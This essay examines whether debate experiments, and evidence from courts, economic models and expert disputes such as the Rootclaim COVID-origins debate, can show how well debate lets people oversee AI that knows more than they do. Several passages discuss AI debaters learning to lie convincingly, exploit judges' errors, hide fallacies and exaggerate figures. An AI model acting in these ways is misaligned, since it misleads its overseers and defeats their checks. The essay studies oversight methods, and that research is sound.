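# Is Debate a Reasonable Test Bed for Overseeing AI?

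## What debate is meant to do, and why it is hard to test

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise systems more capable than they are.

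Researchers have since tested debate mostly on questions whose answers they knew but the judges did not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, survey these experiments and call the results mixed. How much weight the results deserve depends on how much such experiments can reveal about overseeing AI that knows more than its overseers. Courts and disputes between experts offer older evidence about similar contests, though they only partly resemble AI debate.

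### The oversight problem

Irving and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field its reader has never studied. Suppose an AI system wrote it. Developers steer AI models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This can work even for things the scorer could not produce. For example, someone who cannot program a simulated robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one.

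The proof is different because the reader cannot recognise a good one either. The reader can see every page, but a false lemma on page 1,729 looks much like a true one. The reader's score therefore measures how convincing the proof looks, and a model trained on such scores learns to write convincing proofs, valid or not.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues describe a game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
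2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge's instructions could be as simple as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as programs have done in chess and Go. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate, as in step 2.

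In the proof example, one debater, Alice, claims that the proof is wrong and that Lemma 23.8 contains the first mistake. Her opponent, Bob, replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands almost none of these terms, so the debaters keep narrowing the disagreement until it rests on a single inference that the judge can check. The judge never works through the rest of the proof, but has reason to trust it because Alice had every incentive to attack it elsewhere and chose this spot.

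A counting problem shows how much the narrowing can reduce what the judge has to check. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some hundred-digit number, a range too large for anyone to check directly. She also states how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after roughly 330 halvings the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime.

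Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one system supplies a piece of evidence x and H checks it, the method covers the questions in the class NP, those whose "yes" answers are easy to verify once someone has shown the evidence. With two debaters taking turns, the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

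∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until H rules in her favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates of this form cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

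The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final check. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy. For real people and models, they rely on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and they hope that both debaters will do so at every Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone. If the hypothesis is false, the same training produces skilled liars. They consider this an empirical question and expect the answer to depend on the setting.

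*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might argue that debate training had made an AI agent honest. The hypothetical agent does research inside an AI company, on problems that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The developer would need to show that the agent had not held back winning strategies during training, and that it could not win with false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. The argument would also depend on the assumption that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Experiments with judges bear most directly on that assumption.

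### The testing dilemma

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain why debate experiments are awkward to design. Debate is for questions that have no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train their models on it directly. But experimenters need a source of truth to tell whether the judge chose correctly. If they use a proof already known to be valid, they are testing debate where it isn't needed, and if they don't know whether the proof is valid, they can't check the judge's verdict.

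Experimenters get around this by starting with simple, verifiable questions and dividing up the knowledge. They keep an answer key but hide it from the judge, so the question is as open to the judge as a real one would be. A task chosen in this way is a test bed for the method. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose programming problems and logic puzzles so that they could audit the judge's verdicts. They say that whether their findings carry over to subjects without an answer key is a hypothesis for further work.

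Ajeya Cotra proposed a more elaborate version, called sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) worked it out in detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenters choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Their example is medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has, but also from a lot of outdated and debunked material. People without medical training try to get reliably good advice from the model using the oversight method being tested, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Once these non-experts are satisfied with the result, experts grade it.

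If the non-experts match the experts, the method has made up for their lack of expertise. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael infers from this that experts using the same method could reliably supervise work beyond their own level. Sandwiching cannot test that extrapolation, because the experiment has no standard higher than the experts' judgment.

Bowman and colleagues also ran a trial, using ordinary chat instead of debate and an answer key instead of experts. On a set of school, university and professional exam questions, participants averaged 57 per cent alone and 75 per cent with a model's help, while the model alone scored at most 66 per cent. Experts were estimated to score 90 per cent. The design was workable but needed adjustments. The researchers excluded two of the ten people recruited for the trial's two tasks, because they did so well unaided that the model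 had no room to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would. The researchers acknowledge that this removed a central difficulty, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use.

### People in place of AI debaters

In 2019 no AI system could debate competently in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having two people debate and a third judge. They saw no need to wait for better AI, because much of the uncertainty was about the judge, and whether people can tell an honest debater from a misleading one is a question for psychology. They guessed that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it.

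Irving and Askell also listed what a suitable task needs. The experimenters must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. A complete proof of the answer must not fit within the debate's length limit, or there would be nothing to argue about. The judge must also be able to check something. If two debaters have seen how a coin landed and the judge never will, one can keep saying heads and the other tails. They also worried that human "tells", such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a lie, could let the honest side win debates it would not win against an AI system.

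In the original game the debaters choose their own answers, but in these experiments the experimenters assign the correct answer to one debater, called the honest debater whatever that person's motives, and a wrong answer to the other. Irving and colleagues recommended this in 2018 because people tend to tell the truth, and debate can't be tested unless someone lies. They added that honesty is the best strategy if the honest debater wins against every possible liar, but no experiment tries them all. Irving and Askell warn that a study with randomly chosen debaters could find that honesty wins when more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. In one of their own informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, a lay judge who had misunderstood the question sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

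In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) carried out the proposal at New York University with competitive debaters as a proxy for future AI. Humans no longer need to stand in for AI, as Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, argue both sides before human judges.

### What to compare debate with

Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 80 debates out of 100. That figure means little unless we know how the judge would have done without the debates. Experimenters usually find this out in one of two ways.

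In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge questions a single adviser, who is randomly assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The adviser may write twice as much per turn as each debater, so that the judge can receive the same amount of argument in both settings. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore measures what an opponent adds. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person scores an expert that cannot be trusted. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, say it also has the structure of an everyday situation in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

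Consultancy only partly resembles everyday use of AI models, because everyday models do not argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser scores exactly 50 per cent in consultancy, by construction. If the adviser argued for the answer it thought right, and was right nine times in ten, the same judge would score 90 per cent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Elasky and colleagues instead compare debate with "open consultancy", in which the adviser defends its own answer. When debate beats ordinary consultancy, the result shows that an opponent protects judges from an adviser who is wrong half the time, but not how much an opponent would add to a mostly accurate one.

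The direct-answer baseline is simpler: the judge answers without hearing any arguments. Comparing these answers with those given after a debate shows whether the debate added anything to what the judge already knew. Carro and colleagues point out that this avoids crediting debate when people already knew the answer or when a model's training data included the question. In their own study, they get the same protection by asking each judge for an answer before the debate begins.

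This baseline is harder to beat on some tasks than on others. A judge who has not read the story can do little better than guess, so a few genuine quotations should raise the score even if the arguments around them are poor. When the judge sees everything the debaters see, a gain is harder to achieve and more meaningful. For tasks with a source text, Kenton and colleagues also compare debate with the accuracy of a judge who has the text. They would count it as strong evidence for debate if judges who heard a debate but lacked the text did at least as well.

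### The argument for the test bed

The argument that these experiments can teach us about future oversight depends on four premises. If all four hold, a judge's success with debate in a study is evidence that an overseer would succeed with it against AI that knows more than the overseer does. If any of them fails, the finding may be sound but apply only to the study.

1. *The study's judge, like a future overseer, cannot know the answer but can check some evidence.* A judge who may not read a story can confirm that a quotation comes from it, much as the reader of the long proof can confirm a single inference.

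2. *An access gap can stand in for an ability gap.* An access gap exists when the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. The reader of the proof faces an ability gap: every page is available, and the skill to follow it is missing. Irving and colleagues made the substitution knowingly, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", because most AI systems of 2018 were weaker than people. Kenton and colleagues object that advanced AI will probably also surpass people in reasoning and mathematics, and that experiments should include such differences.

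3. *The study's judges err as real overseers would.* Michael and colleagues note that their judges came to each question with no strong opinion about it. An overseer may hold firm views, some of them mistaken, and AI debaters could learn to win by playing on such errors, which is known as judge exploitation.

4. *The study's debaters argue as AI trained to win would.* Michael and colleagues allow that some dishonest strategy might defeat debate altogether and that their debaters failed to find it. In that case their judges would owe part of their accuracy to the liars' mistakes.

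## What courts show about finding truth through opposing advocates

For centuries, courts have had opposing advocates argue before judges and jurors who did not witness the events in dispute. That experience looks like an existing test of debate.

Samuel Bowman, who led the sandwiching trial, defended the comparison while taking questions after his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023). Someone in the audience asked why he did not copy peer review instead. In peer review, an author argues for a claim she believes, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it without having to argue for the opposite.

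Bowman replied that such arrangements work because people are confident that someone who wants to argue for a claim also believes it. He did not want to assume this of language models, whose motives may be alien. His situation was therefore more like a criminal trial, where "everyone's motives are somewhat suspect" and societies do use opposing advocates. He acknowledged that debates over open-ended questions might give models more freedom to choose which version of a claim to defend.

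Bowman's design also resembles a court in that each advocate has a fixed side and knows something the judge does not. Advocates must back factual claims with evidence the judge can inspect, such as a scientific paper or a program the judge can run. But his reply explains only why someone who can trust nobody might want an adversarial procedure, not whether that procedure finds the truth. Courts can help answer that second question only to the extent that they work like AI debate.

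### Where a trial and an AI debate differ

Court results are weaker evidence about AI debate if the successes depend on a safeguard that AI debate lacks or the failures come from a handicap that it avoids.

Advocates in court often do not know the truth. A defence lawyer may have only the client's word, whereas in most debate experiments both debaters know the correct answer. AI debaters working on an unsolved scientific problem could be as unsure as the lawyer. On this point courts resemble the future use of debate more closely than the experiments do, so the courts' record is stronger evidence. Another questioner asked Bowman what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong and neither thought of the decisive objection. He answered that the judge would have to verify the sources and the logic, and that a successful case would often come close to a proof.

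Courts seldom learn whether their verdicts were right. Jurors go home without finding out, and a trial judge can repeat a mistake for a whole career. Bowman wants debate judges to practise on questions with known answers and to hear how they did. Because nobody has checked most court verdicts for accuracy, they are weaker evidence both for and against using opposing advocates to find the truth.

Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury, and expert witnesses may also damage their reputations. An AI debater's reward depends only on the judge's decision, so a lie reduces that reward only if it makes the judge less likely to side with the debater. The honesty of witnesses in court is therefore weak evidence about the honesty of AI debaters.

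Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, exclude much relevant material, as Damaska noted in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). Some exclusions protect jurors from being misled, and AI debate has no equivalent protection, but it also avoids the exclusions that hide the truth. Damaska also describes how lawyers who prepare a witness can alter what the witness remembers, so that the witness sincerely reports the lawyer's version. A debater quoting from a text cannot change the text, so court errors that begin with a coached witness are weak evidence against AI debate.

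Courts also suffer from unequal advocates, a problem that AI debate can largely avoid. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) models trials in which each side pays for its own investigation. Each side's wealth limits what it can find, which can create large inequalities. Two copies of one AI model can have the same skill and computing budget, although one may still have the harder side to argue. We can therefore learn little about AI debate from a wrongful verdict caused by a poor defendant's overworked lawyer.

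In court, the parties have some choice about which positions to defend. Prosecutors drop weak charges, lawyers decline cases and defendants plead guilty. Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing early experiments on trial procedure, point out that the overwhelming majority of legal cases with competing interests settle before trial. The cases that remain are probably closer than average. In debate experiments, the experimenters assign the answers, so a debater must defend even a hopeless one. This difference in selection makes trials weaker evidence about debate, and they may understate how well opposing advocates would do on ordinary questions.

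Because the burden of proof in a criminal trial is on the prosecution, a jury that thinks the defendant is probably guilty should still acquit. An acquittal may therefore mean "innocent" or only "not proven". Bowman wants a similar burden on both debaters, so that a judge stays at 50–50 until one of them has made a comprehensive case, even if that debater has argued better. He would accept many unresolved debates as long as the resolved ones were right. A debate experiment that forces a choice between two answers has no such burden of proof and can't leave a debate unresolved.

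Shin's economic model in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* suggests that the burden of proof matters a good deal. It compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two interested parties. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator investigating alone is on average as well informed as they are, because the burden can be placed on the party more likely to hold evidence, whose silence then counts against it. Copies of one AI model know the same things, so a judge has less to gain from assigning the burden this way, which makes courts weaker evidence about debate.

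Besides finding the truth, courts also aim to protect defendants' rights, settle disputes and leave the parties feeling fairly treated. In one of the experiments Diamond and Zeisel reviewed, students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial way of presenting evidence, although France and Germany do not use it. A procedure can survive for centuries because people find it fair, so its survival is weak evidence of accuracy, the only thing an overseer wants from AI debate.

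The most important difference between courts and AI debate is training. A busy trial lawyer might argue hundreds of cases in a career, before different juries. An AI debater can argue many thousands against the same judge, or against a model trained to imitate that judge, and each verdict makes it more likely to reuse the tactics that won. A third questioner asked Bowman whether the dishonest debater might learn to hide its fallacies exactly where people fail to notice them. He replied that he was imagining a small group of heavily trained judges, and suspected a careful judge would eventually learn to resist any fallacy that opponents kept pointing out. If some flaws in human reasoning can't be corrected this way, he said, "then none of this works". Courts have never faced advocates with this much practice against a single judge, so their record is weakest as evidence about trained debaters.

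### How often verdicts are right

Even a court exactly like AI debate would be useful evidence only if we knew how often its verdicts were right. Damaska thought the accuracy of real legal systems could hardly be studied, because researchers would first have to establish what happened in each case by a better method than the trial.

Comparing two decision-makers' verdicts on the same cases can partly show how accurate they are, even when the correct verdicts are unknown. Kalven and Zeisel, in *The American Jury* (1966), asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that they had tried before a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of cases. If every case has one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong in each of the other 22 per cent. Averaged across judge and jury, accuracy was therefore at most 89 per cent.

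Finding a lower limit takes an assumption. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.78

which gives p of about 0.87. But judge and jury heard the same witnesses. A confident eyewitness who picked out the wrong man could have misled both, and their agreement would then have hidden the error. The more mistakes they share, the further accuracy can fall below 87 per cent, and the agreement rate cannot reveal by how much. Nor would a firm figure settle the case for opposing advocates, since it would not show how the same judges and jurors would have done under another procedure.

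### Why opposed parties reveal the facts

Economists have modeled when competing advocates should lead a judge to the truth. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), assume that the parties know the facts and can withhold them but not forge them. Suppose a judge is about to make a different decision from the one she would make with all the facts. If at least one party prefers the fully informed decision, that party gains by disclosing what is missing. When this holds for every possible mistake, the judge reaches the fully informed decision. The condition is always met when two parties are fighting over a sum of money, because any error that benefits one costs the other money.

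Opposing advocates can show a judge every record that matters, even if each discloses only what helps their own side. For example, the buyer of a used van sues the seller, claiming that the brakes were faulty on the day of the sale in May. The seller produces clean inspections from January and March. Both are genuine, and a judge who takes them at face value will find for the seller. A warier judge might ask why there is nothing from May, but only if she suspects that a May record exists. She doesn't have to suspect it, because the buyer's lawyer produces a mechanic's note, dated two days before the sale, that records a brake fluid leak. If the garage had repaired the leak the next day, the seller would now produce the invoice.

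If the evidence were a table of pressure readings instead of the mechanic's note, the buyer's expert might tell the judge that the readings show a leak, and the seller's expert that they are normal for that kind of van. Nobody would be hiding anything, but the table would not help her decide whom to believe. Milgrom and Roberts's result assumes that the judge draws the right conclusion from a fact once she has it, which fails when she cannot interpret the evidence. Disclosure by rivals can therefore close an access gap, but it leaves an ability gap open unless the advocates can break the interpretation into steps that the judge can check, as Alice and Bob did with the long proof.

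*Dueling Experts Evidence Production and Imperfect Verification* also allows parties to forge evidence. In its model, an expert produces good evidence if it supports his side and fabricates worthless evidence otherwise, so the two experts always contradict each other. One of them always presents whatever good evidence is available, so the judge always receives it but sometimes mistakes it for fabricated evidence. The remaining errors come from the judge misreading the evidence, and an opponent who reveals more does not prevent them.

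In both models, the evidence is already available to the parties. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers who will look for it. In its model, searching for evidence on either side of a case takes effort and succeeds with probability x. If evidence is found on both sides, it cancels out, and the decision is the same as if nobody had found any. The court cannot observe effort, so it can pay investigators only according to the decision.

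Payment by result gives a single neutral investigator little reason to search on both sides, but it gives each of two opposing advocates a reason to search on her own side. Suppose each search succeeds with probability x = 0.4, and the investigator earns a fee whenever the evidence moves the court one way or the other. Searching on one side earns the fee 40 per cent of the time. Searching on both earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x), or 48 per cent. The second search adds only 8 percentage points because a success there often cancels the first. If x is a half or more, the second search adds nothing, so no fee is large enough to encourage it. An advocate paid only for winning has no chance of the fee unless she searches. If she does, she wins when she finds something and her opponent does not, which has probability x(1 − x), or 24 per cent.

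AI debate also rewards participants according to the verdict, so the argument applies fairly directly. Debaters therefore have a reason to look for evidence and for flaws in the other side's case. The argument assumes that the judge will recognise what they find.

A neutral court has no stake in the result, although the opposing parties have better information. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court as comparing the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and an idealised neutral court as averaging a sample of the evidence. Neither method is always more accurate.

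### Trials in the laboratory

Legal scholars call a procedure adversarial when the parties' lawyers present the evidence to a largely passive judge, and inquisitorial when the judge leads the questioning, as in much of continental Europe. In the early 1970s John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began comparing the two in experiments at the University of North Carolina.

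Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied what advocates do with evidence they can withhold. They gave 104 first-year law students the case of a man who had stabbed a friend during a tavern fight and claimed self-defence. The students spent points to obtain facts about the case, with each fact requiring more points than the last, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were told to win for a client and could earn money from a favourable verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found were favourable.

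Students working for a client searched harder only when the evidence was against them. With 25 per cent of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, while students working for the court bought about 20. They also passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues then matched students in pairs to see what a judge would receive from both sides together:

| Facts found, for and against the weaker side | Two students working for the court | Two students working for opposing clients |
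|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 36–64 |

Opposing advocates always shifted the balance of facts toward the side with the weaker evidence, but did not give the judge more facts in total. Lind and colleagues saw some merit in this, because an investigation may turn up an unrepresentative sample of the facts, and the extra search corrects for that. But when the sample was representative, the shift made a strong case look weaker than it was.

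In an AI debate, the debater defending the wrong answer will usually have the weaker evidence and the most reason to search for more. A judge who weighs the two sides' quotations will then think the evidence is more evenly balanced than it is in the source text. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers behave like these students. A lawyer with many clients may seek a plea bargain when the evidence looks weak and spend the time on a case she can win. An AI debater can neither settle nor switch to another case, so on this point the experiment resembles AI debate more closely than it resembles legal practice.

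In a better-known experiment by the same group, Thibaut, Walker and Lind biased half of their student judges to expect guilt by first reading them similar cases, most of which involved unlawful conduct (*Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, 1972). All the judges then heard 50 statements about a tavern fight, 25 favouring each side. Either one person read out all 50, or a prosecutor and a defender read out 25 each. The format made no significant difference for unbiased judges, but biased judges convicted significantly more often when one person presented everything.

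This seems to suggest that opposing advocates protect a judge against her own preconceptions. Damaska denied that the result showed anything about finding the truth. The judges heard ready-made facts and had no reason to doubt them, so the procedure resembled closing speeches more than the examination of witnesses. The case also had no correct verdict to check against, so the judges who followed their bias might have been right. Debate experiments avoid the second problem by using questions with known answers.

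Diamond and Zeisel objected that the laboratory versions of the two systems differ more than the real ones. Continental courts also have opposing lawyers, who may question a witness after the judge has finished. The best arrangement might lie somewhere between the two laboratory versions, whichever does better in experiments. Bowman's design is such a mixture, since his judge talks freely with both debaters and can ask for evidence.

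In a later experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker and colleagues found that which procedure worked better depended on what the honest side knew. They set up disputes between "Mr Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr Wrong", who deserved to lose and was hiding a fact that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and the referee only decided, while in the inquisitorial version the referee ran the inquiry. When only Mr Wrong knew about the fact, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr Right had a clue to what his opponent was hiding, the adversarial version did better on both counts.

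Most debate experiments resemble the second condition, or go beyond it, because both debaters have the whole text and the honest one can look up whatever the other leaves out. The first condition would recur if an AI system won with a false argument whose flaw its opponent could not find. Tests in which the honest debater has all the information may therefore make debate look better than it is.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used part of the same data to study disputes in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones. Shin's model had implied the opposite for cases where one party was better informed, since adversarial referees could draw conclusions from silence. In the experiment, adversarial referees tended to divide the stake equally, much as an undecided judge of a debate might stay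 at 50–50.

### Opposing experts

Jurors face something like the ability gap when two expert witnesses contradict each other on a technical matter. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, built a simple version of this situation in which 324 students answered multiple-choice maths problems. For each problem, the experimenters picked two other students as "experts" and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for each participant who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The participants knew about these payments but did not know which expert was which. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers or leave the problem blank, and a control group worked alone.

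When the experts could only name an answer, hearing them raised the chance of a correct choice by an estimated 14 percentage points, though the margin of error just included zero. Most of the benefit came from problems where both experts told the truth, even though one was paid to mislead. Participants tended to believe the experts when they agreed. Debaters trained to win would be unlikely to help a judge in this way.

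Penalties for lying made a large difference. When each lie cost an expert 15 dollars, far more than a lie could earn, the gain rose to 56 points. Even a one-dollar penalty, which a successful liar could easily afford, produced a gain of 51 points. This supports the worry that courts succeed partly because of perjury laws and professional reputations. The experimenters could punish every lie because they had the answers, but nobody could fine an AI debater as reliably on a question without an answer key.

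The version closest to AI debate had no penalty for lying. Each expert had up to three turns to give reasons and respond to the other, and participants then read a transcript. The expert paid to mislead always lied and the other always told the truth, so their claims always conflicted and participants had only the arguments to help them tell who was honest. The arguments helped them do about 44 points better than the control group. However, the liars were students with little practice, who could pick their reasons from a short menu.

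Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, went back to the experiment to see who had benefited. They divided participants by their scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. In the control group, the weaker half earned 9 cents a problem and the stronger half earned 16. With an exchange of reasons, the weaker half earned 27 cents and the stronger half earned 34. The estimated gap was 7 cents in both conditions, which suggests that weaker and stronger participants gained about equally. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude instead that reasons closed the gap, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant, but only the precision of the estimate had changed.

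The difficulty of the problem mattered more. Boudreau and McCubbins called a problem hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. Participants who read the experts' reasons still did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones, and the gap was at least as large as for students working alone. They had the whole problem in front of them, so no further disclosure could have helped. They lacked the ability to follow the mathematics, and hearing both sides did not make up for it.

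## What disputes between experts show

Boudreau and McCubbins showed both of their experts the correct answer. Outside the laboratory, experts usually disagree because nobody knows the answer. A layperson who listens to them can learn which facts both sides accept and which claims they can't defend under questioning, but can seldom find out whether the more convincing side was right. Without a known answer, nobody can score the dispute as a test of debate.

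Real experts also choose their sides. A doctor who argues that a drug works usually believes it does after looking at the trials. If doctors are right more often than not, a patient can do well by siding with the majority and ignoring the arguments. A debate experiment removes this shortcut by assigning each debater a side. So when a layperson picks the right expert in a real dispute, that is weak evidence that the arguments alone would have been enough.

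Sometimes both sides of a dispute are wrong. Experts in one field have read the same journals and learned the same methods, so they can share a mistake that neither side will expose. Two copies of one AI model would share even more mistakes. Most debate experiments cannot reveal this problem, because one debater always has the correct answer.

### The Rootclaim debate

A public debate about the origin of COVID-19 came unusually close to the form of an AI debate. Rootclaim, a project of the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, applies probability theory to disputed questions. It had concluded that the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, accepted and argued that the virus passed to people from animals (zoonosis). Scott Alexander, who held the stakes, described the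 debate in March 2024 in *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Each side staked $100,000, a large share of Miller's wealth. They agreed on two judges with scientific training and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Will van Treuren had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on virology. The debate took about 15 hours over three sessions, covering the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to weigh the evidence. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the genetics. In each session, the judges and the opponent asked questions at length after the prepared arguments. The judges decided separately and could each declare a draw, but both chose zoonosis.

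On some points the debate narrowed the disagreement to something a judge could look up without knowing any virology. Wilf cited a newspaper report of 92 suspected cases from as early as November 2019, before the first confirmed case on 11 December. Miller replied that investigators for the World Health Organization had followed up these patients and found no COVID-19. Alexander later gave the details in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. The investigators started with 76,253 hospital records, picked out the 92 that best fitted the disease, and rejected all of them after a closer clinical review. They also tested blood from the 67 patients they could trace, and every test was negative. But they took the blood more than a year after the illnesses, when antibodies could have faded, and wrote that they could not exclude earlier infections.

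The facts that held up were harder to weigh. Miller's best evidence was that the first confirmed patient worked at a seafood and wildlife market in Wuhan, and that about half of the first 40 patients had links to it. The best evidence for Wilf's side was a sequence of twelve genetic letters that helps the virus infect human airways and that no other known virus in its family has. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had joined a 2018 grant proposal to add sequences of this kind to bat viruses. Miller answered that the funder had rejected the proposal, that American partners would have done that part of the work, and that the institute had no virus similar enough to start from.

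Both sides combined such facts using Bayes factors. The Bayes factor of a fact is its probability if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If the facts are independent, then

final odds = starting odds × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

About one resident of Wuhan in 10,000 sold goods at the market, so Miller put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear there at 1 in 10,000. If a virus from animals were certain to appear there first, an outbreak at the market would favour zoonosis by a factor of 10,000. Wilf wrote after the debate that even a virus from animals had less than a 3 per cent chance of starting at that market. He also thought a figure below 1 per cent for a leaked virus was overconfident, because the market was crowded and the same people came back every day. On his figures, the factor is at most 3. The two men could have agreed about every patient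 at the market and still have differed more than 3,000-fold over how strongly the outbreak there favoured zoonosis. No document contains the right number, and neither side could break the question into steps that would have led the judges to it.

### What the verdict can and cannot show

In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf, who lost the debate, blamed how the two sides had chosen their numbers. He had made his figures less extreme to allow for mistakes in his reasoning, and Miller had not. Wilf argued that when the judges could not tell who was right, they settled on a rough average, which favoured the more extreme side. For example, he said he could have put the chance of the twelve letters arising naturally at one in a million, but he used a factor of only 20. Set against Miller's factor of 10,000, that leaves odds of 500 to 1 for zoonosis. With a factor of a million,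 the same two facts would favour a leak by 100 to 1.

An AI debater trained to win could easily learn to exaggerate its numbers in this way. Exaggeration probably did not decide this debate, because both judges described the calculations as secondary. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words of reasons before attempting a calculation, and then questioned whether the method was appropriate at all. Van Treuren also worked out his answer intuitively, and was relieved when the calculation agreed. Alexander compared six people's calculations, including the judges' and his own, and found that they spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Much of that range came from Miller, who had meant his most extreme odds as a joke at Rootclaim's expense. The estimates from the four people who had taken no side still differed by a factor of 50.

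Wilf also thought that Miller's skill might have swayed the judges more than the evidence did. Miller had slides ready for almost every challenge, and Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew the subject better than anyone in the world. Nobody can separate a debater's ability from the strength of his case in a single debate between sincere opponents. Experimenters could ask the same two people to swap sides in front of new judges and see whether Miller still won. Wilf wanted future debates to be in writing, with more feedback from the judges during the debate. Alexander sympathised but doubted that either change would have altered the result.

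People who followed the debate seem to have distinguished between winning and being right. On Manifold, a prediction market, bettors at first gave Wilf's side a 70 per cent chance of winning, then moved towards Miller as the recordings came out. In a separate market on whether the virus had come from a laboratory, the estimate fell only from about 70 to 60 per cent. Many of those bettors may never have watched the debate, but some may have thought that Miller was just the better debater. Alexander went from 50–50 to 90 per cent for zoonosis, while Wilf became more confident of a leak.

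Before the debate, Miller estimated that each judge had a 20 per cent chance of siding with Wilf, so the chance of losing both was 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. He noted that this assumed uncorrelated votes. Two judges who hear the same speakers can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, as with the judges and juries in Kalven and Zeisel's study. A survey of 168 scientists also favoured zoonosis, as did a panel of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions), who gave it a 75 per cent probability. But the superforecasters named the debate among the ten sources they had found most interesting, and all these people were drawing on much the same research.

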